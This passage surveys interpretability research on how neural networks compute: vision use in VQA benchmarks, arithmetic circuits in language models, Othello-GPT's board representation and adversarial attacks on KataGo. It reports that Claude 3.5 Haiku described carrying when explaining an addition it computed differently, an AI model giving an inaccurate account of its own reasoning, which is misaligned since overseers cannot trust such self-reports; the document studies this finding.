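
The results on missing images could support three conclusions: that a benchmark doesn't require vision, that a model didn't use vision on a particular question, or that the model has no visual stage.

There is good evidence that models can answer parts of some benchmarks without the images. On ReXVQA, both the text-only model and the models without special training did far better than chance. Other benchmarks clearly require the images. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, average accuracy on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, rose from 12% without the image to 89% with it.

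A small gain from the image is less conclusive, because the models may just be bad at interpreting it. On MedXpertQA-MM, the models that Ahmed and colleagues tested gained only about one point, but Gemini-3-Pro gained 40, which suggests that the images contain useful information. A loss of accuracy suggests that the image affected the model's answers. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a language model with an added vision component, did 14 points worse with the image when judging how much light surfaces reflect.

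It is harder to tell whether a model used the image on a particular question. A model that can guess an answer may still check it against the image, just as inference networks that could have relied on the hypothesis often followed the premise. A better test keeps the question and changes the image. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) pairs each question with two images that have opposite answers. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice, so it scores exactly 50% and never gets both images right.

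Ahmed and colleagues replaced the correct image with a blank one or one unrelated to the question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if the image were relevant in 74% of cases when it was blank, 38% when it was a wrong image of the same general kind, such as another chest X-ray, and 24% when it came from a different field. These rates are probably too high, because the automatic judge counted more such answers than people did. But the model clearly ignored the image's content on some questions and detected the problem on others.

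Asadi and colleagues explicitly do not draw the third conclusion, that the models have no visual stage, and their B-Clean results are evidence against it. All three models had failed every remaining MMMU-Pro question without the image, yet they answered 67% to 73% of them correctly with it. A model that ignored the image would mostly have repeated its wrong answers, and guessing again would have been right about 25% of the time. Some of the gain may come from questions that the models had declined to answer without an image, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

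Results for later models are even clearer. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 960 questions from ten benchmarks, each reduced to two options. Without the image, the models scored between 49% and 60%. With it, Gemini-3.8-Flash rose from 55.2% to 93.5% and GPT-6-Luna from 54.3% to 88.4%. Their plain mirage scores would be 59% and 61%, but corrected for chance they are only 12% and 11%, so nearly all of the two models' accuracy above chance on these questions depended on the image.

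A network can use the image without carrying out every stage of the engineer's program. Kang and colleagues also gave two-option questions to four networks that, like CLIP, match whole pictures with captions. These networks averaged 96% and 99% on two tests of naming a flower or the main object, but only 53% and 52%, close to chance, on two tests that required skills such as comparing positions or counting. Four vision-language models that process the image and question together averaged 93% and 94% on the first two tests, and 70% and 61% on the others. The CLIP-like networks could recognise objects, but relations between the objects hardly ever affected their answers.

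Ye and colleagues tested a task closer to the engineered sequence. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B a plot of labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. The model had to find the right point before it could read the coordinate. After training on simpler plots, its accuracy on plots with 20 points rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Accuracy fell to zero when a grey rectangle replaced the plot. Training the model separately to identify the point and to read the coordinates of a named point worked almost as well. This suggests that the model can combine the two steps as an engineer's program would. To confirm this, researchers would have to change the model's internal record of which point it had found and check whether it then read the coordinate of a different point.

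## How language models add numbers

A language model that completes "36 + 59 =" with 95 is right, and the dispute is about how it computes the answer. This case involves no hidden hospital token or missing image.

Schools teach the engineered method of addition. To add 36 and 59, a student adds the units (6 + 9 = 15), writes down the 5, carries the 1, and then adds the tens with the carry (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). A program can do this for numbers of any length with two stages per column, a digit sum and a carry. If networks rediscover engineered stages when they learn arithmetic, a network that adds correctly should contain both.

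Most studies look at a single pass, in which the model reads the problem and runs through its layers once to produce the next token, without writing out intermediate steps. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes. In many models, every number up to about a thousand is one token, so the model reads "226" as a single symbol and has to produce the whole answer in one step.

### A bag of heuristics

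Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the method inside Llama3-8B, and reported similar results for Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. All four learned from general text. The problems had two numbers and one of the four basic operations, and the researchers kept only those that the model solved correctly. They found the important components by swapping activations, which are the internal values a network computes:

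1. Run the model on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and store its activations.
2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", but replace the output of one component with the stored output.
3. Measure how far the probability of 158 falls and the probability of 38 rises.

Only a few attention heads had much effect, and these copied the numbers and the operator to the equals sign's position. The rest of the computation took place in the MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that process the information at each position. A probe could recover the correct answer at the equals sign starting about halfway through the network.

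To test whether these components were enough, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of every other component with its average over all arithmetic problems. Let S be the score of the correct answer divided by the score of the model's top answer. Then

faithfulness = (S with only the circuit intact − S with nothing intact) / (S of the full model − S with nothing intact).

The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations. Faithfulness is only a proxy for accuracy, because a circuit can score high even when a wrong answer narrowly ranks first. In the middle and late MLP layers, 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness.

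Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active in subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to a property of one number in the problem, such as whether the first was even, and passed that information to later layers. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules whose small effects add up to an answer.

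The table shows how this could work for 226 − 68, with each rule adding one point to every answer that fits it. The rule for 150 to 180 belongs to a real neuron, and the other three illustrate types of rule that researchers have found.

| Rule | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both numbers even, so the answer is even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
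| Answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Only 158 fits all four rules. None of the rules involves subtracting 8 from 6 and borrowing from the next column, and each can be applied without the result of another.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. The criterion was loose, since a neuron counted as a match if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with those that fit the rule.

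Nikankin and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the rules mattered. In the first, they switched off all the neurons of one type of rule. Accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on problems that didn't fit. A partial loss would be expected if several other rules also contribute to the right answer. In the second experiment, they switched off neurons from several of the rules that applied to each problem. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer from these applicable rules brought accuracy close to zero.

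The account explains the models' mistakes less well. Llama3-8B had more matching neurons on the problems it got wrong than on those it got right, and their total contribution to the correct answer was only slightly lower.

Pythia's rules built up gradually during training. Removing them lowered accuracy at every point tested, and copies of the model saved along the way showed no sign of an earlier method that the rules replaced.

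Nikankin and colleagues caution that people chose the categories of rule, so they would miss or misname any pattern the network uses that doesn't make sense to a person. They also note that the models process multi-digit numbers as single tokens, whereas the school method depends on separate digits, so models that process one digit at a time might work differently.

The rules also leave part of the calculation unexplained. A rule such as "the answer lies between 150 and 180" describes when a neuron responds, but the neuron can respond correctly only if something has already estimated 226 − 68.

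### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, offer an explanation for that part. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right, respectively.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the vector for a number a is well described by nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, which it goes round once each time a increases by T. The circles and the straight line for a together form a shape like a spring, which they call a generalised helix.

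A network can add two numbers by representing each as an angle on a circle and adding the angles. On a clock, for example, an hour hand that starts at 9 and moves forward 5 hours ends at 2.

| Steps per turn | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
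| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It ends in 95 |

The 100-step circle would be enough to give the last two digits if the angles were exact. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error turns 95 into 94 or 96. On the ten-step circle they are 36° apart, so an error is much less likely to change the last digit. The straight line can separate 95 from 195, which share a position on both circles. This procedure has no carry, because a single angle on the 100-step circle represents both digits together.

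To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with a different first number, then replaced that number's internal vector. Inserting the true vector for the original number raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.34. The increase was 7.21 with a vector calculated from the helix, 6.13 with a general-purpose summary of the true vector, and 3.09 with a polynomial in the original number. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

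GPT-J adds two numbers in stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices of the two numbers to the equals sign. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems, and replacing these neurons' inputs with values from simple periodic formulas preserved about three quarters of that performance.

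The central step remains unobserved. Adding angles should require something like the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y,

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this calculation in the model. They also found weaker evidence for the helix of the sum in Llama3.1-8B, which is the most accurate of the three, and suggest that rotation may be one of several methods working together. The helix was a poorer description for some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5.

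### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a replacement for its MLP layers that uses 30 million "features", most inactive at any moment and many easy to interpret. They then traced which features influenced which others, and tested the result by changing features in the original model.

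For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other path fixes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be wrong by almost 5 in either direction without changing the answer, so neither path has to calculate the sum exactly. The model has also memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have. But it gets the tens digit from the estimate, not by adding 3, 5 and a carried 1 as in the school method.

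When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. They traced the answer again within that conversation and found the same features as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, but develops its own method of calculating during training without such a guide. A model's description of carrying is therefore not evidence that it uses that method.

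The feature for adding 6 and 9 also appeared in text that did not look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year of publication, 1995, from the volume number and when the journal began. Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. This shows that the feature is more general than a memorised answer to one kind of problem, and that the model uses the digit sum.

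Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even then it captures a small part of what the model does. They chose the examples in their study, which include addition and two-step factual recall, from the cases where the method worked.

### Do the three accounts conflict?

The helix and the rules found in individual neurons largely describe the same behaviour at different levels. The helix describes how a model represents numbers. A neuron that reads the circle with two steps will look like a rule about odd and even answers, one that reads the circle with five steps like a rule about remainders, and one that reads the straight line or the largest circle like a rule about a range. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku are divided in a similar way, with one for the answer's rough size and the other for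 its last digit.

The rules might be how the model performs the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find, though nobody has tested this. Many neurons, each responding to its own combination of ranges and remainders, could together build the helix of the sum without any of them multiplying cosines.

Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules and argue that periodic features are only part of it. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a definite algorithm, in which one group of layers builds the sum and a later group reads it. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models cannot explain the disagreement. But Kantamneni and Tegmark covered only sums of numbers below 100, while Nikankin and colleagues intend their account to cover four operations and larger numbers. A model could use an orderly method for small sums and looser rules elsewhere.

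Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found more structure than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. They selected neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond to the pair of digits in one column, such as the 7 and 1 in the units column of 347 + 231. While the model computed that sum, they replaced the activations of only the units group with those from 261 + 512. The correct answers are 578 and 773, so if the group controls only the units digit, the model should answer 573.

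In Llama 3 8B, the intervention produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The intended answer gained more probability than any other combination of the two answers' digits. But in the units test on Llama 3 8B, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability and the intended one gained only 31. About 30 points went to numbers that did not combine the two answers' digits, so the swap also disrupted the calculation. Both models read a three-digit number as one token, so they learned to separate its digits during training.

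About 60% of the neurons in each layer examined belonged to one of these groups, compared with the 1.5% that were enough for Nikankin and colleagues. The figures don't contradict each other, because the two teams selected neurons differently, one by how well they distinguish digit pairs and the other by their effect on the answer. But swapping so many neurons at once is an imprecise test.

The main experiments used only problems without a carry. To test whether the units group also controls the carry, Baeumel and colleagues took the group from 347 + 415, where the units add up to 12, and inserted it into 347 + 231. If the group controlled both the units digit and the carry, the answer would have changed from 578 to 582. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the units digit changed but the tens digit mostly did not. The carry apparently comes from another part of the network.

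Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics are parts of these digit groups. In a small sample, a neuron that responded to even answers belonged to the units group, and one that responded to answers from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. If this is right, large models have the digit-sum stage, although it consists of many overlapping rules. The evidence for a separate carry stage is much weaker, and Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use its estimate of the sum's size instead.

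### Small transformers that carry

Small networks trained only on addition give a different result. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers, with one token per digit. Training used 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible problems, so the model could not answer the rest from memory.

A network that writes the answer from left to right cannot follow the school method in its usual order, because it has to determine whether the thousands digit needs a carry before it has written the hundreds, tens or units. Quirke and Barez found that three attention heads divide the work. For the thousands digit, one head collects the sum of the two thousands digits. Another determines whether the hundreds produce a carry or add up to exactly 9, in which case they would pass on a carry from the tens. The third determines whether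 the tens produce a carry.

Removing the head for digit sums raised the network's error on problems without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08.

The method uses only the two columns to the right, so Quirke and Barez predicted that it would fail when a carry has to travel further. The network handled 45 + 55 = 100 but was unreliable on 445 + 555 = 1000. It had learned both engineered stages, but its version of the carry was incomplete.

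Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a clearer separation in two-layer networks that added three-digit numbers and produced all the digits of the answer at once. The first layer adds the digits in each column. In the second layer, attention determines which columns need a carry, and the MLP then adds it.

When Kruthoff removed the last MLP, the networks still got at least 90% of digits right in problems without carries, but at most 14% of the digits that needed a carry. Adding 1 to the wrong digits by hand corrected all of them, so the networks had done everything except add the carry. When one attention head was removed from the second layer instead, the networks still added every carry that was needed, but they also added some that weren't. This division of labour is unusually close to an engineer's for a neural network.

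Kruthoff also reports suggestive evidence of the same method in three language models, each with 7 billion parameters (adjustable values) and additional training. But even the small networks did not extend the method to longer numbers until their training included some longer examples.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, solved the problem of long carries. They trained 46 small transformers, nearly all with two or more layers, on addition, subtraction or both. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems. The 27 of them that could add all contained the same basic method, which puts each column in one of three states:

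- The digits add up to 8 or less, so the column cannot produce a carry.
- They add up to 10 or more, so it must produce one.
- They add up to 9, so the outcome depends on the column to the right.

In 555 + 448, the hundreds and the tens each add up to 9, so whether they carry depends on the column to their right. The units add up to 13 and produce a carry, which makes the tens carry and then the hundreds, so the answer, 1003, begins with a 1. Designers of computer chips use the same three states (carry, no carry and uncertain) to speed up addition. The networks have therefore learned a method that engineers also use, though not the one that schools teach.

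Quirke and colleagues tested this by keeping only the components they had identified and replacing the rest with average values. One five-digit network kept 94% of its accuracy with 48 of its 152 components, but none with 48 components chosen at random. In four networks, they also changed only the carry that should decide a digit, and that digit changed as predicted. They don't claim that large language models work the same way.

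### Column sums and carries in a newer model

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a general language model that reads numbers one digit at a time. They gave it 10,000 problems, each with three ten-digit numbers to add. At a digit in the middle of the answer, probes identified the last digit of the column sum with 98.6% accuracy and the carry from the right with 96.8%.

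Wen and colleagues argue that the model represents the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. They calculate this quantity, the carry potential, as

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds digit, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

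If the model's estimate of Φ is slightly noisy, most mistakes should occur when Φ is close to a whole number, where a small error changes the carry. Wen and colleagues found this pattern, and the mistakes fit a typical error in Φ of about 0.05. But a model that looked only one or two columns to the right, like Quirke and Barez's network, would also fail mainly in these borderline cases.

They also tried to change the carry inside the model by shifting the final layer's vector from the average for problems with a carry of 1 towards the average for those with a carry of 2. The model's answer changed from 4 to 5. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two groups of problems also differ in the digit the model is about to write. The shift would therefore favour a 5 even if the model had no separate representation of the carry.

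Another experiment distinguishes the two stages better. Wen and colleagues replaced inconsistent digits in the model's answers with digits calculated from the probes' readings. The new digits were right 96.0% of the time when calculated from the probe's column sum and the true carry, but only 90.5% of the time when calculated from the probe's carry and the true column sum. The information about the carry is therefore less reliable than the information about the column sum.

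The strongest models of 2025 made similar mistakes with long numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that all the models it tested did poorly as the numbers grew longer. Two types of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one, the model misaligned the numbers and so added the wrong digits together. In the other, the model carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when a column added up to 10.

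The second type largely fits a simple formula. If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 2%, that probability is 82% for 10 borderline columns and 36% for 50. A method can therefore get each column right almost every time and still fail on most long problems.

### Why the methods differ

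Tokenization partly explains which method a model uses. A model that reads "347" as one token doesn't receive separate digits to line up in columns, and it has to produce all the digits of the answer at once. The small transformers that learn to carry all read each digit as a separate token, and so does Qwen3-4B. But Llama 3 8B handles the columns separately even though its tokens group digits together, so tokenization does not fully determine the method.

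Whether a network learns to handle long carries also depends on its training data. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more and 10 add up to exactly 9. The chance that a carry starts in the units and passes through the next three columns is therefore 0.45 × 0.1³, or 0.045%. A network trained on random problems can ignore such cases with almost no loss of accuracy. Quirke and colleagues made 60% of their training problems unusually difficult, with many more long carries. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) similarly contrasts a small transformer trained on multiplication, which built an explicit representation of the carry when the problems were suitably formatted, with large language models, whose training data had never required a systematic carry.

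Network size has a less obvious effect. The networks of Quirke and colleagues had about 10 million parameters, far fewer than the 10 billion possible five-digit problems, so they needed a general method. Large models have billions of parameters, and there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so a collection of partial rules can cover them. But spare capacity does not prevent a network from learning to carry. Kruthoff's three-digit networks learned to despite being large for their 500,500 problems. A network can also be too small. Giving one-layer networks more problems with long carries made training faster but did not lower the final error, which fell substantially only when Quirke and colleagues used a second layer.

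A small network trained only on arithmetic does not necessarily learn to carry either. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a small model that learned modular addition, in which the total starts again from zero at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. The model's neurons matched the periodic formulas of the rotation method almost perfectly. Rotation suits this task, which has no columns or carries.

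The large models differ from the small ones in tokenization, training data, task and size, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. An experiment could measure the effect of tokenization by training the same small transformer twice on the same sums, once with a token for each digit and once with a token for each number.

### Adding with written working

The mechanisms found in a single pass do not limit what language models can do in mathematics. A model that writes out its working can add one column, write down the digit and the carry, and read both in the next pass, so each step requires only a small sum. A model can also write a program or use a calculator.

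The steps a model writes out may not be the ones it used to reach its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described a carry that it had not used. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests for this by disrupting the part of the written reasoning that computes or uses a carry, then checking whether the digit in that column changes. If the digit changes, the answer depends on the written carry; otherwise, the model may have obtained the digit in another way and written the steps alongside it.

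The same study questions whether the circuits found so far are the only ones that add, or even the main ones, because they poorly explain carrying, which is essential to the task. Removing a neuron can prove that it matters, but the network may still have other routes to the same answer. Kruthoff's evidence is convincing because the errors after each removal were exactly those that a missing carry would cause. No study of a large language model has yet isolated the carry as clearly.

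## Board games: tracking the position with many local rules

Looking for a carry inside a language model is hard because nobody knows in advance what form it takes. Board games are easier to study because researchers can work out the exact position after every move and compare it with what a network contains. To list the legal moves, a programmer would store the board, update it after each move and then check which moves the rules allow. Researchers have looked for these stages in networks trained only on lists of moves.

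Most of this work uses Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows where each disc went but not its present colour, which may have changed several times. To update the board, a programmer would write a few lines of code that work for every square, checking all eight directions from the new disc and flipping any discs the move had trapped.

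### Reading and editing the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each square was an arbitrary token, so the input did not indicate that B4 is next to C4, or that there was a board. In new games, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization cannot explain this, because a network trained without any games that open on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02% on sequences it had never seen.

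Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. A two-layer probe was wrong for only 1.7% of squares near the top of the network, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong for about 26%. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20% because of the choice of labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) instead labeled squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, and found that linear probes were over 99% accurate from the fourth layer on.

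Some of that accuracy is possible without computing any flips, because a square is occupied if it appears in the list of moves, and many discs never change colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore measures how much of the board can be predicted this way, and counts only the accuracy above that level as evidence that a network tracks flips.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the board. They altered its activations until the probe's output changed for one square, for example from white to black on E6, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. In 1,000 positions from legal play, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors (missing or illegal moves) after the edit, compared with 2.68 without it. In 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59, so the network is very unlikely to have been recalling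 familiar positions.

The edit worked best when the researchers repeated it in five successive layers. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original colour. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the board to scratch paper that several layers fill in while others are already using it.

### Rules for particular squares

These experiments do not show how the network works out the board. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*. They looked for neurons whose output pushes the network's vectors in the directions that the probes read, then traced what switches those neurons on and off.

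One neuron in the second layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as a player's discs if that player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. An earlier neuron blocks it if B4 has not been played. The rule is a good guess, but it can be wrong. Suppose the move to A4 traps discs on a diagonal, while B4, C4 and D4 all belong to the opponent and E4 is empty. No disc in the row changes colour, but the neuron still shifts the network's estimate for all three squares towards the wrong owner. The correct owner then emerges only in later layers, after other rules have outweighed this one.

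The rule also applies only to those squares, so the neuron does not respond to the same arrangement one row down. Lin and colleagues concluded that the network probably builds the board from many such rules, each adding a little evidence about a few squares. If two rules add 2 points each in favour of "yours" for B4 and a misfiring rule subtracts 1, the total is still clearly "yours". The probe readings are consistent with this, as those for a given square often rise and fall over the early layers before settling around the sixth.

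A transformer could not easily update the board move by move, as a programmer would. The board after move 30 depends on the board after move 29, which depends on the board after move 28, and so on. But a layer can use only what lower layers have computed for earlier moves. Eight layers allow only a few such steps in a row, and a game can last 60 moves, so the network has to work out most of the flips in parallel.

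The rules for legal moves are tidier. A move is legal if the empty square is next to a straight line of the opponent's discs that ends in one of the player's own. A row of n squares contains (n − 1)(n − 2) such patterns, counting both directions, so a row of eight contains 42. The eight rows and eight columns give 672 and the diagonals another 364, for a total of 1,036. This includes 76 patterns for the four centre squares, which are never empty. Lin and colleagues found neurons in three of the later layers that detect 75.2% of the patterns almost perfectly, and 90.6% when they also counted slightly less reliable neurons.

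*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fitted a short decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from the state of the board. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer well. Replacing well-described neurons with their trees kept the network's accuracy high, but removing those neurons sharply reduced it.

The researchers also switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a diagonal. They then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. Outside the central 16 squares, the move lost more than 90% of its probability in 34.4% of cases with the targeted pattern and 7.9% of cases with a different pattern. The neurons evidently follow their rules, but the network often has another way to predict the same move.

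### The board is there, but the update routine is not

Othello-GPT is the clearest example of a network that computes an engineered stage in a different way. It represents the board position, which a programmer would also store, and editing that representation changes its moves as the rules of Othello require. Researchers have also identified some of the parts that compute the position, and these differ from the loop a programmer would write. Most of the other cases lack at least one of these pieces of evidence. For the "bag of heuristics" in arithmetic, for instance, researchers have no equally complete intermediate result that they can read and edit.

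This account is still incomplete. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm. More than half the neurons in the sixth layer do not fit a short rule. Singh and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Maar, which found that some circuits pass changes of ownership from one move to the next, and these circuits are not short rules.

### Does the network treat the same board as the same?

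Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, after which the same continuations are legal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks' predictions reflect this. They took two openings that lead to the same board, generated continuations that the network accepted after one opening, and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. They also had networks play out whole games while randomly replacing some of the networks' moves with other legal moves.

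They used Othello-GPT and a second network that Li and colleagues had trained on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, keeping the rest for testing. The first two rows of the table come from Li and colleagues.

| | Random games | Championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal top choices | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Squares the best probe got wrong | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Same board, same continuations (1 is perfect) | 0.98 | 0.00 |
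| Fully legal games, no moves replaced | 100% | 100% |
| Fully legal games, 1% of moves replaced | 99% | 66% |
| Fully legal games, 10% of moves replaced | 97% | 5% |

Othello-GPT passed, so its local rules together produce a consistent board in nearly all positions. The championship network scored 0.00, partly because a single rejected continuation counts as failure and the test openings come from random games, unlike those in its training. The games with replaced moves are stronger evidence, because they require only legal moves. The two networks' training games differed in both number and style of play, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered more.

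Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast with taxi routes in Manhattan. A network trained on shortest routes chose a legal next turn almost every time, and a probe identified its current intersection in 91% of cases. But when they replaced 10% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8%. When they replaced half the turns of a network trained on random walks, 97% of its routes were still valid.

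*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether Othello networks rely on the board position. The researchers gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained networks to predict the labels from a small number of examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position. On this measure, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, no better than one that started from random values (0.708). When the researchers trained networks to write out the board, the boards often contained errors but still allowed the correct legal moves. They concluded that such networks often recover just "enough of" the board to find those moves.

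This is compatible with accurate probes. If a probe is right about each square 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right only 53% of the time (0.99⁶⁴). The arbitrary labels are also a demanding test, because a network can represent the whole board and still learn a new task from other information, such as the order of the moves.

### Rings of stones in Go

Random tests can miss a failure that an opponent would find. In Go, players place stones on the points of a grid, and touching stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo was the strongest public Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022. It combines a network that judges positions with a search through possible moves. The search is ordinary code, unlike the look-ahead that researchers have found inside a chess network.

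Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The program gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacking program loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

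A programmer would find a group by marking one stone, then every touching stone of the same colour, and so on until no unmarked ones remain. The empty points next to the marked stones are the liberties. Because the marks prevent the routine from going round a ring and counting the same stones twice, it treats a ring like any other shape. It does not determine whether a group will survive, which depends on future moves. KataGo's code applies the rules of capture correctly. The mistake is in the network's forecast, which the search relies on.

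The ring itself seems to cause the misjudgement. In a discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer reports that the error often disappears when an edit breaks the ring but keeps the position's other important features. Wang and colleagues compared a position that had a complete ring with one that differed by a single stone and did not. The network's activations were similar up to layer 25, then diverged strongly in a few places in layer 26.

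The learned method therefore fails to follow connected stones in some shapes. It may pass information between neighbouring points without recording where the information started, so the network counts the same evidence of safety again after it travels round a ring of stones. That would explain the failure, but nobody has traced the procedure, so it is still unknown whether Go networks rediscover the engineered stage.

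### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022. The original attack soon stopped working, and won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023 that searched 32 positions per move. But new attacks succeeded after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and also tried their own defence, in which KataGo and its attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The project's web pages *Adversarial policies in Go* and *Iterated adversarial training* give more win rates. All the attacks in the table use rings.

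| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
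| After nine rounds, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

The defences made attacks harder, but the network did not learn a general way of judging rings. Attackers defeated it again by varying the size of the ring or the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a person.

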